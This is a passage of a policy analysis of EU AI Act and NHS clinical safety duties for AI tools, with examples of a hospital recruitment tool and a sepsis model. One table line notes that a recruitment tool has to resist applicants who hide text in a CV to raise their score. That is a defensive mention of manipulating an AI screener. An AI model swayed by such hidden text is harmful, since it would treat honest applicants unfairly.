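| 15 | Reach suitable accuracy, robustness and security | Resist applicants who hide text in a CV to raise their score |
| 17 | Run a quality management system | Follow written procedures for testing and updates |
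| 43 | Complete a conformity assessment | Show before sale that the tool meets the requirements |
| 72, 73 | Monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents | Collect results from customers and look for patterns |

These duties also address problems other than shared defects. Article 10 requires the provider to consider the geographical and practical setting in which customers will use the tool, which should reduce mismatch. Article 14 requires the provider to design the tool to help staff stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on its output, which should reduce misuse.

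How much the provider must check depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider defines itself. This purpose includes the context and conditions of use specified in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation, according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A narrower purpose leaves the provider less to prove, as with the FDA's intended use. If the purpose covers only large hospitals in one country, a small hospital elsewhere has to notice that the evidence does not apply to it.

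Monitoring after sale is the provider duty that a small deployer would find hardest to replace. Suppose the hospital receives 200 applications a year, 20 of them from nurses who trained abroad. The tool shortlists four of these nurses (20%) and 54 of the other 180 candidates (30%). The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −9 to +29 percentage points, so the hospital cannot tell whether there is a real difference. A provider with the same figures from 100 such hospitals could narrow the interval to between 8 and 12 points. It would still have to find out whether the nurses' qualifications explained the gap, and the pooled figure could hide a much larger problem at one hospital. The provider would also need the hospitals' data, and Article 72 allows for deployers to supply it but does not oblige them to do so routinely.

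### The deployer's duties

*Article 26*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, sets out the hospital's main duties. The hospital must use and monitor the tool according to its instructions, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it controls the input data, it must ensure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must keep any logs it controls for at least six months and tell candidates that it is using the tool. If it is a public authority, it also may not use a tool that is missing from the EU's database of high-risk systems.

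If the hospital has reason to think that the tool may pose a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority. It must also report serious incidents immediately. The Act's definition of these includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination against applicants could count even if nobody was physically hurt.

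Article 26 does not require the hospital to measure the tool's accuracy on its own applicants before relying on it. The Omnibus makes one such test, for bias, easier to do lawfully. Its new Article 4a allows deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but states that they have no obligation to look for bias. A hospital that uses sensitive data this way has to show that other data would not be enough, restrict access, and delete the sensitive data afterwards. A large employer with a data protection team may manage this, but a hospital with one personnel officer probably won't try.

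Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. The duty covers public bodies and private providers of public services for most Annex III uses, as well as organisations that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The public hospital would have to assess its recruitment tool, but a private retailer with the same tool would not. The hospital would not need an assessment for its deterioration tool if that tool is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

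Before first use, the deployer describes how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It identifies the people affected and the harms they might suffer, and explains who will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It sends the results to the national authority. Under the Omnibus, the deployer can refer to or copy relevant parts of its data protection assessment. The Omnibus also says the AI Office, part of the European Commission, must produce a questionnaire to simplify the work.

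These questions are well suited to finding failures that a provider cannot see. For example, the personnel officer may realise that the one manager who reviews rankings also has a target for filling posts quickly. But the assessment of harms draws on the provider's information, and the hospital can complete the document without running the tool. In similar cases, Article 27 also lets a deployer rely on an earlier assessment or one from the provider. This saves a small organisation work but risks repeating whatever the provider overlooked.

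### Self-assessment and notified bodies

The provider of the recruitment tool carries out its own conformity assessment. Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* lists the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17 and examines its technical documentation to decide whether the tool meets the requirements. It also verifies that its development process and monitoring plans match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. No outside body has to review any of this before the sale.

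Some other systems are assessed by a notified body, a private organisation that an EU country has designated for this work. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) traces which procedure applies to which system. With the Omnibus changes, the procedures are as follows.

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems in Annex III | A notified body, although the provider may do it if it has fully applied harmonised standards |
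| All other Annex III uses, including recruitment and credit scoring | The provider |
| Medical devices, lifts and other products in Section A of Annex I | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body |
| Vehicles, aircraft, machinery and other products in Section B of Annex I | Decided by the product's own law, since most of the AI Act does not apply directly |

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the EU has recognised as a way to show compliance with a law.

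The recruitment tool is not certified in the usual sense, because no outsider has confirmed that it meets a standard, but it has the same CE mark as a device that a notified body has examined. Under Article 48, the notified body's identification number follows the mark where such a body took part. A buyer who knows this can tell the two apart, but a personnel officer may easily take the mark alone as proof of an independent check.

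The first section's invented example assumed that developers always carry out the upstream check because they cannot sell without it. Under self-assessment, they cannot lawfully sell without a declaration, but they could sign one without doing the check properly. If 70% of providers did the work properly and the rest only signed, the upstream check would catch about 34% of failures instead of 48%. Fines should discourage this, and Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives ceilings of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of most duties. How much the fines deter providers depends on how likely an authority is to ask for the file.

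Self-assessment is defensible because the provider knows the system best and outside assessors have had little practice with recruitment or credit models. The Commission can extend notified-body checks to the other Annex III uses, but under Article 43(6), reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, it must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It may struggle to judge how well self-assessment works if nobody routinely examines the results.

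Jacobs and colleagues are more worried about what happens after the first assessment. When a notified body assesses a biometric system under Annex VII, it also audits the provider's quality management system afterwards and can retest the AI system. Annex VI has no equivalent, so a self-assessing provider checks its quality system and monitoring plan only once, unless it substantially modifies the product. This difference matters for AI in particular because one early assessment cannot detect drift. It can be confirmed in the text of the two annexes, although the four work for Germany's accreditation body, which oversees certifiers and might be expected to favour outside assessment.

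### AI in medical devices

The deterioration tool would probably need assessment by a notified body under EU device law, so it would also be high-risk under the AI Act. The European Parliament had wanted to move all the product laws into Section B, which would have left AI requirements for devices to device law. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the final deal moved only the machinery law. Medical devices remain in Section A, and the AI Act's requirements for them apply from 2 August 2028.

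A device developer can include the AI requirements in its existing assessment and quality system, so it may not have to do everything twice. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must also specify where product law already gives equal or better protection, so that particular AI Act duties can be limited.

The Omnibus also closed a gap that Jacobs and colleagues had found in the original Act. Some product laws let a notified body examine a product without auditing the company's quality system. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 added the audit but dropped the requirement to examine the AI system's technical documentation, so they warned that some assessments would cover only the company. The final Article 43(3) requires the audit, the examination of technical documentation and continued surveillance of the quality system. Where a notified body is involved, the AI in a lift or a medical device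 will therefore get more outside scrutiny than a tool used to decide who gets a job or a loan.

Jacobs and colleagues identify another remaining gap. Developers of most custom-made medical devices do not need a notified body, even if the device is in a high risk class. Because the AI Act uses that requirement to classify products as high-risk, the AI in such a device can fall outside the high-risk rules.

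### When a deployer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that the system becomes high-risk.

A hospital group that sells or uses the recruitment tool under its own name becomes the provider, although a contract can divide the work differently between the companies. It is harder to tell when modifying the tool makes the group its provider. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Moving a shortlisting threshold within the range in the instructions should not count as substantial. Retraining the model on the hospital's own past appointments probably would, unless the provider had planned for it.

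This makes some mismatches harder for deployers to fix themselves. A hospital that finds the tool unreliable for candidates with foreign qualifications may have the data to adjust it, but doing so could make the hospital responsible for documentation, a quality system and a new conformity assessment. A small hospital would be wiser to ask the provider for a fix and stop using the tool for those candidates in the meantime.

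A thinly resourced deployer could unexpectedly become a provider by changing a system's purpose. Suppose the personnel officer has no recruitment software and sets up a general-purpose chatbot to score CVs. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so the hospital may have become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then owe the duties in the first table, from risk management to conformity assessment, even though it hasn't built anything. How much a deployer must do to change a system's purpose is open to argument, and an authority might treat a single question to a chatbot differently from a standing procedure for every vacancy.

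When responsibility moves in this way, the original provider must help. The Omnibus specifies that this means supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The original provider has no such duty if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can therefore put that restriction in its terms. A hospital that ignores it takes on the provider's duties without a right to the information needed to carry them out.

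### What model developers pass down

The recruitment tool may contain a language model from another company. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them documentation that helps them understand the model's capabilities and limitations and comply with their own duties. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, input and output formats, and information about the training data. Test results are not on the list, so even with complete documentation, the developer of the recruitment tool could still have to measure how often the model misreads a CV.

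Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. However, Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. The open-source exception to that rule does not cover general-purpose models. The Omnibus added fines for breaking Article 25(4).

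The hospital is not entitled to the model documentation unless it becomes a provider itself, so it learns about the language model only through the recruitment tool's instructions. A limitation known to the model developer reaches the personnel officer only if the developer records it in the documentation and the tool's provider then includes it in the instructions.

### Delays and relief after the Omnibus

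The Annex III rules were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 and the product rules a year later. The recitals of the adopted Omnibus, *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), attribute the delay to late standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities.

Under Article 111(2), a system placed on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply to it is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. Its provider can keep selling new copies in the meantime. If the system is intended for use by public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private clinic could therefore buy an unchanged 2027 recruitment tool in 2032, and neither the clinic nor the provider would have any high-risk duties. The exemption also gives providers a reason to avoid major redesigns, which is a problem for tools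 whose performance drifts.

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 already applies, but the Omnibus softened it. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge among their staff. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", without guaranteeing any particular level. Cooley describes this as a shift of the duty towards the Commission and member states. The final text requires those bodies to help, but providers and deployers must still act. Article 26 still requires competent, trained people to oversee high-risk systems, so the change affects the hospital's recruitment tool less than its everyday chatbot.

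The relief for small firms mostly helps small providers. They can use a simplified form for technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept, and scale their quality system to their size. The Omnibus extended both concessions to "small mid-cap" companies, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as having fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies can also simplify parts of the quality system.

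A small hospital gets much less. It can use the questionnaire for its rights assessment and whatever training material the Commission and member states provide, but Article 26 applies to it just as it does to a hospital with 50 times the staff. A public hospital usually would not count as a small enterprise anyway, because the EU definition generally excludes organisations that public bodies control.

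### Evidence from before the rules apply

Standards turn phrases such as "appropriate accuracy" into something a provider can test. According to Cooley, key standards were still unavailable when the EU agreed the delay. The Commission had proposed to start the high-risk rules only once standards and other tools were ready, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates. If the standards are late again, providers of recruitment tools will have to decide what is good enough and then assess their own tools against it.

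Notified bodies also face a tight timetable. Those that already assess products under other laws may temporarily assess AI requirements if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the recitals, this temporary power lasts 18 months, so it would end at about the same date, six months before the product rules apply. A body whose application was still pending in August 2028 might be unable to assess the deterioration tool.

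Rights impact assessments have had some trials, including one in which Dutch public bodies tried a similar assessment on more than a dozen algorithms. Such trials can show whether officials understand the questions and how long the work takes. Showing that the assessments catch failures would require comparing systems with and without one, and independently finding the failures missed in each group.

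The best-known failure of a notified-body check involved breast implants. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical material, and hundreds of thousands of women received its products. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never inspected the business records or had the implants tested. The French regulator's inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

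In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the law of the time to make surprise visits, test medical devices or examine business records. They had to act only when evidence suggested a device might not comply. EU medical device law now requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years, with tests on samples.

PIP set out to deceive its auditors, whereas most AI developers with a defective product probably do not know about the defect, so an audit should be better at catching their mistakes. But TÜV Rheinland's visits took place on schedule for a decade and revealed nothing, so a count of completed checks would have looked perfect. No notified body will audit the recruitment tool. For the systems they do audit, the AI Act gives notified bodies strong powers, including access to training data and, if other methods fall short, to the model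 itself. They will catch more than TÜV Rheinland did only if they use those powers.

### How much the Act asks of the deployer

The Act assigns most of the work to providers, and there is a good case for this. A provider is better placed to find defects that affect many deployers, and one bias test can serve all its customers. The deployer's duties are mostly things a competent user should do anyway, such as reading the instructions and stopping use of the system when something looks wrong.

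Critics can reply that this leaves the hospital with very little help in finding failures specific to its site. The Act does not require anyone outside the provider to check the recruitment tool, and every customer gets the same instructions. The hospital monitors the tool "on the basis of the instructions", so if the provider never considered small hospitals with many foreign-trained applicants, neither the provider's self-assessment nor the hospital's monitoring is likely to reveal a problem at such a hospital. The rights assessment is the only duty based on the hospital's own circumstances, and it does not require the hospital to measure anything.

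The reply is persuasive for mismatch and misuse. For shared defects, the division of duties is less of a problem than the lack of anyone to verify the provider's share, which the Commission could change by extending notified-body checks. Better instructions would help with the local failures. A provider could tell each customer to run last year's applications through the tool, compare the results with the recruiters' shortlist and report any large differences. The personnel officer could do that in a day or two, and Article 26 would require the hospital to follow instructions on how to use and monitor the tool.

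## Risk assessments written by the deploying organisation

England has had standards for assessing the safety of health software since 2009, so researchers can count how often organisations complete the assessments. They cannot yet do this for the EU's rights impact assessments. The two English standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, cover health IT in general, from patient records to AI tools. Under DCB0129, a manufacturer writes one safety case for its product and can reuse it for every customer. Under DCB0160, each organisation that deploys the product writes its own assessment, even if many others have already assessed the same software.

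### From a list of hazards to a signature

Suppose the small hospital with the deterioration tool is in England. Its assessment would follow the steps set out in *What is the Safety Case for Health IT?* (Habli, White and colleagues, 2018). A clinical safety officer, a clinician with some training in digital safety, leads the work and first defines what the tool does, on which wards and for which staff.

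The hospital then lists hazards, which are potential sources of harm to a patient. At RDaSH, an NHS trust, the safety officer runs a workshop for this with clinical operations and IT staff. McDermid and colleagues describe a common engineering method that prompts such a group to ask what would happen if an output were missing, appeared when it should not, were too large, or were the wrong thing altogether. On the ward, that might mean no score, an alert about a patient who has gone home, more alerts than the nurses can answer, or a score beside the wrong name.

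Next, the group rates how severe the harm would be and how likely it is, and chooses controls for any risk it considers too high. In this invented example, the hospital rates each from 1 to 5, multiplies the two ratings and accepts any risk that scores 6 or less.

| Hazard | Severity × likelihood | Control | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood results arrive late and the tool scores the patient without them | 4 × 3 = 12 | Warn staff when a score uses old or missing results | 4 × 1 = 4 |
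| Nurses treat a low score as an all-clear | 4 × 3 = 12 | Train staff, and let any nurse call a doctor whatever the score | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Alerts come faster than night staff can answer them | 3 × 4 = 12 | Name one nurse per shift to answer alerts | 3 × 2 = 6 |

The second risk is still too high after the control, so the hospital has to find another control, show that the tool's benefits outweigh the risk, or reconsider the project.

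The officer keeps the hazards, ratings and controls in a hazard log. A clinical safety case report then sets out the argument, based on that log, that the tool is safe enough for these wards. After sign-off, the hospital should review both documents whenever the product changes, an incident reveals a new hazard or the hospital retires the tool.

The method works well for mismatch and misuse, because a night nurse knows things about the ward that no developer could. But the ratings are opinions, and only a test on the hospital's own data or a trial on the ward would show whether a likelihood rating of 3 was about right.

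### What a hospital needs from the manufacturer

Hospital staff know that blood results sometimes arrive late, but they cannot fully assess the first hazard in the table because only the developer knows what the tool does without those results.

McDermid and colleagues explain how engineers normally connect faults with harm. In fault tree analysis, engineers start from a hazard and work back to its causes. The hospital could start with a patient whose decline nobody noticed, and trace this to a nurse who missed an alert, an alert that never reached her, or a score that was too low. It can investigate the missed alert, but it cannot explain the low score without knowing how the product works. Engineers also work in the other direction, from each component's known failure modes to their effects on the whole system. For that, the hospital needs a list of those failure modes from the developer.

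For this reason, McDermid and colleagues propose building safety cases from modules. The hospital's argument about the tool on its wards would rely on the product developer's argument about the risk model, which might rely on the model developer's argument about the language model. If the product developer supplies nothing, the hospital has to assume that the scores are sound.

Even good evidence from a developer needs interpreting for the setting where the model is used. A developer may warn that its model does worse on data unlike its training data, but somebody still has to work out which differences on a given ward would matter. McDermid and colleagues regard linking such general warnings to particular hazards as an open research problem.

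In England, the hospital is supposed to get this information from the manufacturer's DCB0129 documents, which include its hazard analysis. In practice, the hospital has to ask for them. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, any health organisation that wants to use a product "can request, and should be provided with" the documents.

### How many tools have an assessment

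*Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) reports the first count of these assessments, based on freedom of information requests to 239 NHS bodies in England. These included hospital trusts, ambulance trusts and integrated care boards, which plan and pay for local services. The requests asked how many digital tools each body used and how many had a safety case report under each standard. Public bodies must by law respond to such requests, but 35 did not. Of the 204 that did, 178 said how many tools they used, for a total of 14,747 deployments, counting a product once for each body that used it.

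| Documents on file | Deployments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,612 of 9,292 | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only | 746 of 8,560 | 8.7% |
| Deployer's only | 415 of 9,014 | 4.6% |
| Neither | 5,982 of 8,536 | 70.1% |

The denominators differ because many organisations answered only some of the questions, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%. The widely quoted figure of more than 10,000 unassessed tools comes from applying the 70.1% to all 14,747 deployments, including those for which Oskrochi and colleagues had no assessment data.

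The first and third rows add up to a completion rate of about 22% for the deployer's own assessment. At that rate, the site check in the first section's invented example would catch just under 12% of failures.

These figures cover all digital tools, and the rate for AI could be higher or lower. One trust started its safety process only in 2022 and applied it only to new systems and upgrades, so recent products such as AI would be more likely to have been assessed. But clinicians can start using some AI tools without going through the hospital's usual buying process. *The NHS's digital blind spot* (Grimes and Oskrochi, 2025) describes well-meaning staff who deploy technology without understanding the safety requirements. *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (Khozam, 2025) reports that NHS England had to tell organisations to stop using unregistered AI scribes.

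### When the upstream check depends on buyers

About three-quarters of deployments (74.7%) lacked even the manufacturer's safety case, required under DCB0129. This complicates any argument for moving work to developers. A device regulator checks products before they go on sale, but nobody does this for DCB0129 safety cases, so enforcement depends on each buyer asking for the document and refusing to buy without it. One respondent told Oskrochi and colleagues that it did not ask for the document, because suppliers should provide it by default, and did not record it either. Another had asked, but some suppliers had nothing to send. Requirements on developers that only buyers enforce can fail for the same reason as requirements on deployers, which is that busy organisations do not do their part.

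A manufacturer may have assessed the product and fixed defects even if the buyer has no copy of the report, because the buyer may never have asked for one. In the invented example, the upstream check would catch about 12% of failures, no better than the site check, if manufacturers had done the work only where the buyer had a copy, but it would still catch 48% if they had all done it. The study cannot show how often manufacturers did the work when the buyer had no copy.

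For products with many customers, the true figure may be nearer the upper one, because one customer who insists is enough to make a manufacturer write a report that all the others can use. If each customer has a one-in-four chance of insisting, the chance that at least one insists is 44% for a product with two customers and 94% for a product with ten. This assumes that customers decide independently and that the manufacturer gives in. The other customers would still lack the information they need for their own assessments unless they also asked for it.

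The two documents also tend to be present or missing together. From the counts in the table, organisations had completed their own assessment for about two-thirds of the tools with a manufacturer's document on file, but for only about 6% of those without one. If the two had been unrelated, about 58% of tools would have had neither, instead of 70%. Perhaps hospitals struggle to write an assessment without the manufacturer's analysis, as McDermid and colleagues would predict, or well-run organisations may be the ones that both collect the manufacturer's document and write their own. In either case, the organisation's assessment rarely makes up for a missing manufacturer's document.

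NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that, for now, health bodies must only "have regard to" the standards. The legal duty is therefore weaker than Oskrochi and colleagues and NHS guidance imply when they describe both assessments as legal requirements. A change in the law in July 2025 allows new standards to be binding, and another in February 2026 allows the duty to cover IT suppliers directly. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the standards.

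With a direct duty on suppliers, the upstream check would no longer depend on thousands of separate requests, but somebody would still have to enforce the duty. No central body currently monitors compliance with either standard, and all the focus groups NHS England consulted found the existing mechanisms insufficient.

### Nineteen hours a year for each tool

*Unfit for the future?* (BMJ Innovations, August 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, examined why compliance was so low. According to BMJ Group, trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time safety officers on average, and integrated care boards had 0.4.

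At 1,600 working hours a year each, 1.3 officers have 2,080 hours, or about 19 hours a year for each of the 107 tools at the average trust in the first study. In that time, an officer has to obtain and read the manufacturer's documents, run the workshop, write up the hazards, follow up the controls and look at every update.

Whether 19 hours is enough depends on how many tools are new. If a first assessment takes an officer 40 hours and a yearly review takes 10, reviewing all 107 tools would take 1,070 hours and leave time to assess about 25 new products a year. In theory, an average trust with no backlog could just about keep up.

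The real capacity is probably lower. Respondents suggested that safety officers usually did the job alongside other duties, and 22 organisations could not say how much time their officers spent on it. At 11 organisations, a senior leader such as the chief nurse or an associate medical director held the role, and would have little time for hazard logs. If other work took half of the officers' hours, the yearly reviews alone would use up the rest.

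Trusts also differ widely from the average. One reported 1,115 tools, which would leave 1.3 officers less than two hours for each. The average organisation had both documents for 34.7% of its tools, but only 17.3% of all tools had both, which suggests that organisations with more tools assess a smaller share of them. So a large trust can also be thinly resourced if it buys software faster than it hires people to check it.

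Oskrochi and colleagues argue that full compliance is achievable because 13 organisations reported both documents for every tool. Eight of these were integrated care boards, which typically have about three tools and do not run wards. The other five were trusts, the largest of which had 50 tools, about as many as the median trust. With average staffing, that trust would have had around 42 hours a year for each tool. It would be useful to know how these five trusts managed it, and whether they counted their tools the same way as other organisations. Some trusts reported only three tools, and one organisation counted only its five core patient record systems.

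According to the follow-up, poor understanding of the standards, immature governance and ineffective processes also contribute to the problem, so more hours alone would not fully solve it. Hospitals need to know which tools they have before they can assess them all, and some organisations refused to answer the original request because they had no central list of their clinical systems.

### What a completed assessment is worth

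Oskrochi and colleagues counted safety cases without judging their quality. They warn that some consist of a lightly edited template, an out-of-date report or a copy of another hospital's assessment. A copied assessment counts as complete, yet may not cover the ward where nurses will use the tool. The officers who write these documents typically have only 9 to 12 hours of training, much of it online.

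Habli and colleagues ran three workshops with 34 clinicians and engineers, then reviewed safety case reports for 20 national and local systems. Clinicians were closely involved and followed a systematic process, but the hazard analysis often lacked depth and clarity, and organisations gave the work too little support. Two of the five researchers worked at NHS Digital, which supported this safety work, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults. The study predates most clinical AI, and AI is unlikely to have made hazard analysis easier.

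The best evidence on how much these assessments can find comes from care pathways rather than software. In *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?*, Liberati, Martin and colleagues (2023) followed teams at nine NHS hospital sites who wrote safety cases for processes such as prescribing and the treatment of sepsis. They carried out 143 interviews and analysed 13 safety cases, which typically identified about 22 hazards each, including some that had previously been hidden. An assessment by people who know the work can therefore reveal problems. But these teams had funding and, in the first phase, training and expert advisers, and one site still failed to produce a safety case.

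Finding a hazard often did not lead to fixing it. Front-line staff could not fix some of the problems they found, and even the hospital's board could not control a few of them. Senior leaders also had to choose between addressing risks that might cause harm and problems that had already hurt patients. In the formula from the first section, these obstacles lower the chance that someone acts on what a check reveals. That chance would probably be lower still for AI, since a hospital cannot repair a defect in someone else's model.

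Missing paperwork is not evidence of harm. Many unassessed tools may be old systems that have worked for years, or clerical software that could hardly hurt anyone. A council of NHS safety officers has argued that old systems with a clean record probably carry less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues disagree, arguing that some faults stay hidden for years. Oskrochi provides paid safety services to health technology companies and could gain from stricter rules, but the examples the group cites are real.

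### Would a local assessment have found the QRISK2 error?

QRISK2 estimates a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. ClinRisk developed it, and the software supplier TPP built it into SystmOne, a patient record system for general practices. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports TPP's account of what went wrong. Some clinical codes were already missing from QRISK2 before TPP added it to SystmOne. TPP then made mistakes when it matched QRISK2's codes to the different set in SystmOne. As a result, QRISK2 could miss or misread conditions in a patient's record.

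The errors began in 2009, and TPP identified them in April 2016. They affected between 260,000 and 270,000 patients at 2,600 practices, or about 100 per practice. Most of the errors were small, and the MHRA (2016) judged the overall risk to be low. The danger was greatest near a treatment threshold. For instance, a patient with a true risk of 11% and a displayed risk of 9% would have appeared to be below the 10% level at which national guidance recommended offering statins.

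A written assessment alone would probably not have found the error. A practice might well have listed "the calculator uses the wrong data" as a hazard and relied on the doctor's judgement as the control, but a doctor who sees 9% instead of 11% has no reason to suspect that the figure is wrong.

A simple test could have found the error. According to Geddes in *QRISK2 review process*, NHS England's letter to practices, the calculator was wrong only when it filled in the patient's details from the record. Scores were correct when a doctor typed in the details or used the online version. A practice could therefore have checked the automatically filled scores of 20 patients against typed-in or online ones in an afternoon. If 2% of its scores were wrong, the sample would have had a one-in-three chance of including at least one of them. If one practice in 20 had done this, about 43 practices would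 have had a wrong score in their sample.

Those practices would also have had to notice a small difference, take it seriously and report it. Since the error lasted seven years, either very few practices made the comparison or nobody followed up what they saw. The number that had completed a DCB0160 assessment is unknown, because neither the 2025 study nor the follow-up covered general practice. Practices are generally smaller than trusts and have less access to safety officers, so their completion rate may well be lower.

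TPP was better placed to run the test. It could have created fictional patients with each relevant condition, compared their SystmOne scores with the online ones, and protected all 2,600 practices at once. The test had to cover the product as TPP sold it, because ClinRisk's online calculator worked and testing that alone would have missed the fault.

Local assessment would have had a better chance of catching another failure that Oskrochi and colleagues cite. A Cerner patient record system sent referrals, drug orders and other instructions to the wrong places, so nobody carried them out. Two years passed before anyone discovered or acted on the fault, and it harmed patients in at least 149 cases. A hospital can check for this kind of problem before launch by sending a few dummy orders and asking each department what it received.

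## Testing an AI tool on the deployer's own data

Local validation means measuring a tool's performance on the deployer's own data, before or during use, whereas staff who write a risk assessment can only estimate how often the tool will be wrong. Local validation is the most direct check for mismatch because it uses the hospital's own patients, laboratory and data feeds, but it requires data and skills that many hospitals lack.

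### Running the tool silently

Mass General Brigham, a large health system in the north-eastern United States, ran an unusually thorough local test of the second version of Epic's sepsis model. Epic also supplies many US hospitals with their patient record systems. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) describe the test in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

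Staff matched each model input to the right field in their own records, then trained the model on about 250,000 past hospital visits. From March to August 2024, it scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, and the record system stored the scores without showing them to clinicians. Hiding the scores matters because a nurse who sees a warning may treat the patient in time to prevent sepsis, and the warning would then look like a false alarm. Testing a tool on old records is quicker, but those records may include results that arrived too late for the tool to have used at the time.

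The team then compared the scores with what happened to the patients. Doctors disagree about how to define sepsis, so the team tried three definitions. Depending on the definition, the same 198,494 visits included between 2,366 and 5,832 cases, and the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. The team counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis. It also read 35 patient records to confirm that its computer queries had labelled cases correctly.

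The table gives the main results under Sepsis-3, the definition that Epic and the hospitals used to train the model. The last four rows depend on the threshold, which here was a score of 9 out of 100.

| Measure | What it shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (AUROC) | How well the scores rank patients who fall ill above those who do not | 0.89 |
| Calibration error | The average gap between predicted and actual risk | 5 percentage points |
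| Sensitivity | The share of ill patients that the tool flags | 82.4% |
| Positive predictive value | The share of flagged patients who turn out to be ill | 11.4% |
| Alert burden | The work that alerts create | 21.2% of visits flagged, or 8.7 for each case found |
| Lead time | The warning before onset | Median of 3.4 hours |

The AUROC of 0.89 is high, but a calibration error of five points is large when only 2.9% of visits involved sepsis. At the threshold used, nearly nine in ten flagged patients did not have sepsis, and the nine hospitals together would have flagged about 250 visits a day.

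The same measures can differ between groups of patients and parts of a hospital. The AUROC was similar across racial groups, at 0.88 for white patients and 0.92 for Black patients. It varied more by location. For predicting sepsis within the next eight hours, it was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly all patients are very ill and so are harder for the model to tell apart.

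The hospital then chooses a threshold that balances missed cases against false alarms. For patients admitted through the emergency department, Dutta and colleagues found that a threshold of 18 gave the best balance. At that threshold, the model caught 69.4% of cases, and staff would have had to assess about five patients for each case caught, but it would have flagged more than a third of these admissions. A hospital should decide how many alerts a shift can answer before it sees the results, because afterwards it is tempting to accept whatever the tool delivers. It can then adopt, adjust or reject the tool. If it adopts the tool, it needs to repeat the test after an update or a change in its own data, such as a new laboratory system.

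### What 20 cases can show

Two of Mass General Brigham's hospitals are critical access hospitals, a US category for small, remote hospitals. In five and a half months, they had a combined 102 sepsis cases under the Sepsis-3 definition, but only 31 and 19 under the other two definitions.

As with the first section's 24 cases, 20 cases would give the small hospital only a rough estimate of its tool's sensitivity. If the tool flagged 16 of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 58% to 92%. To estimate sensitivity to within five percentage points, the hospital would need about 250 cases, which would take more than 12 years to collect at 20 a year. Twenty cases would also be too few to assess subgroups. If ten of the patients were women and the tool flagged eight of them, the interval for women would run from 49% to 94%.

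A small test can still catch a tool that performs badly. Suppose the developer claims 80% sensitivity, and the hospital will reject that claim if the tool flags 12 or fewer of the 20 cases. A tool with that sensitivity would fail the test about 3% of the time. A tool that catches only a third of cases would fail more than 99% of the time, but one that catches 65% would fail only 40% of the time, so the hospital would probably miss the problem.

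Alert burden is much easier to measure, because every patient counts towards it. If the tool flags 300 of 2,000 patients, the interval for the alert rate runs from 13.5% to 16.6%, and the hospital needn't wait to learn who fell ill. The same few weeks of silent running would also show how often blood results arrive late or go missing, which Kopanitsa found to be closely associated with declining calibration.

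### The Epic sepsis model in 2021

The first version of Epic's sepsis model performed so poorly that even a small test could have raised doubts. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic built the model from 405,000 patient encounters and reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that 170 customers with hundreds of hospitals were using it by 2021.

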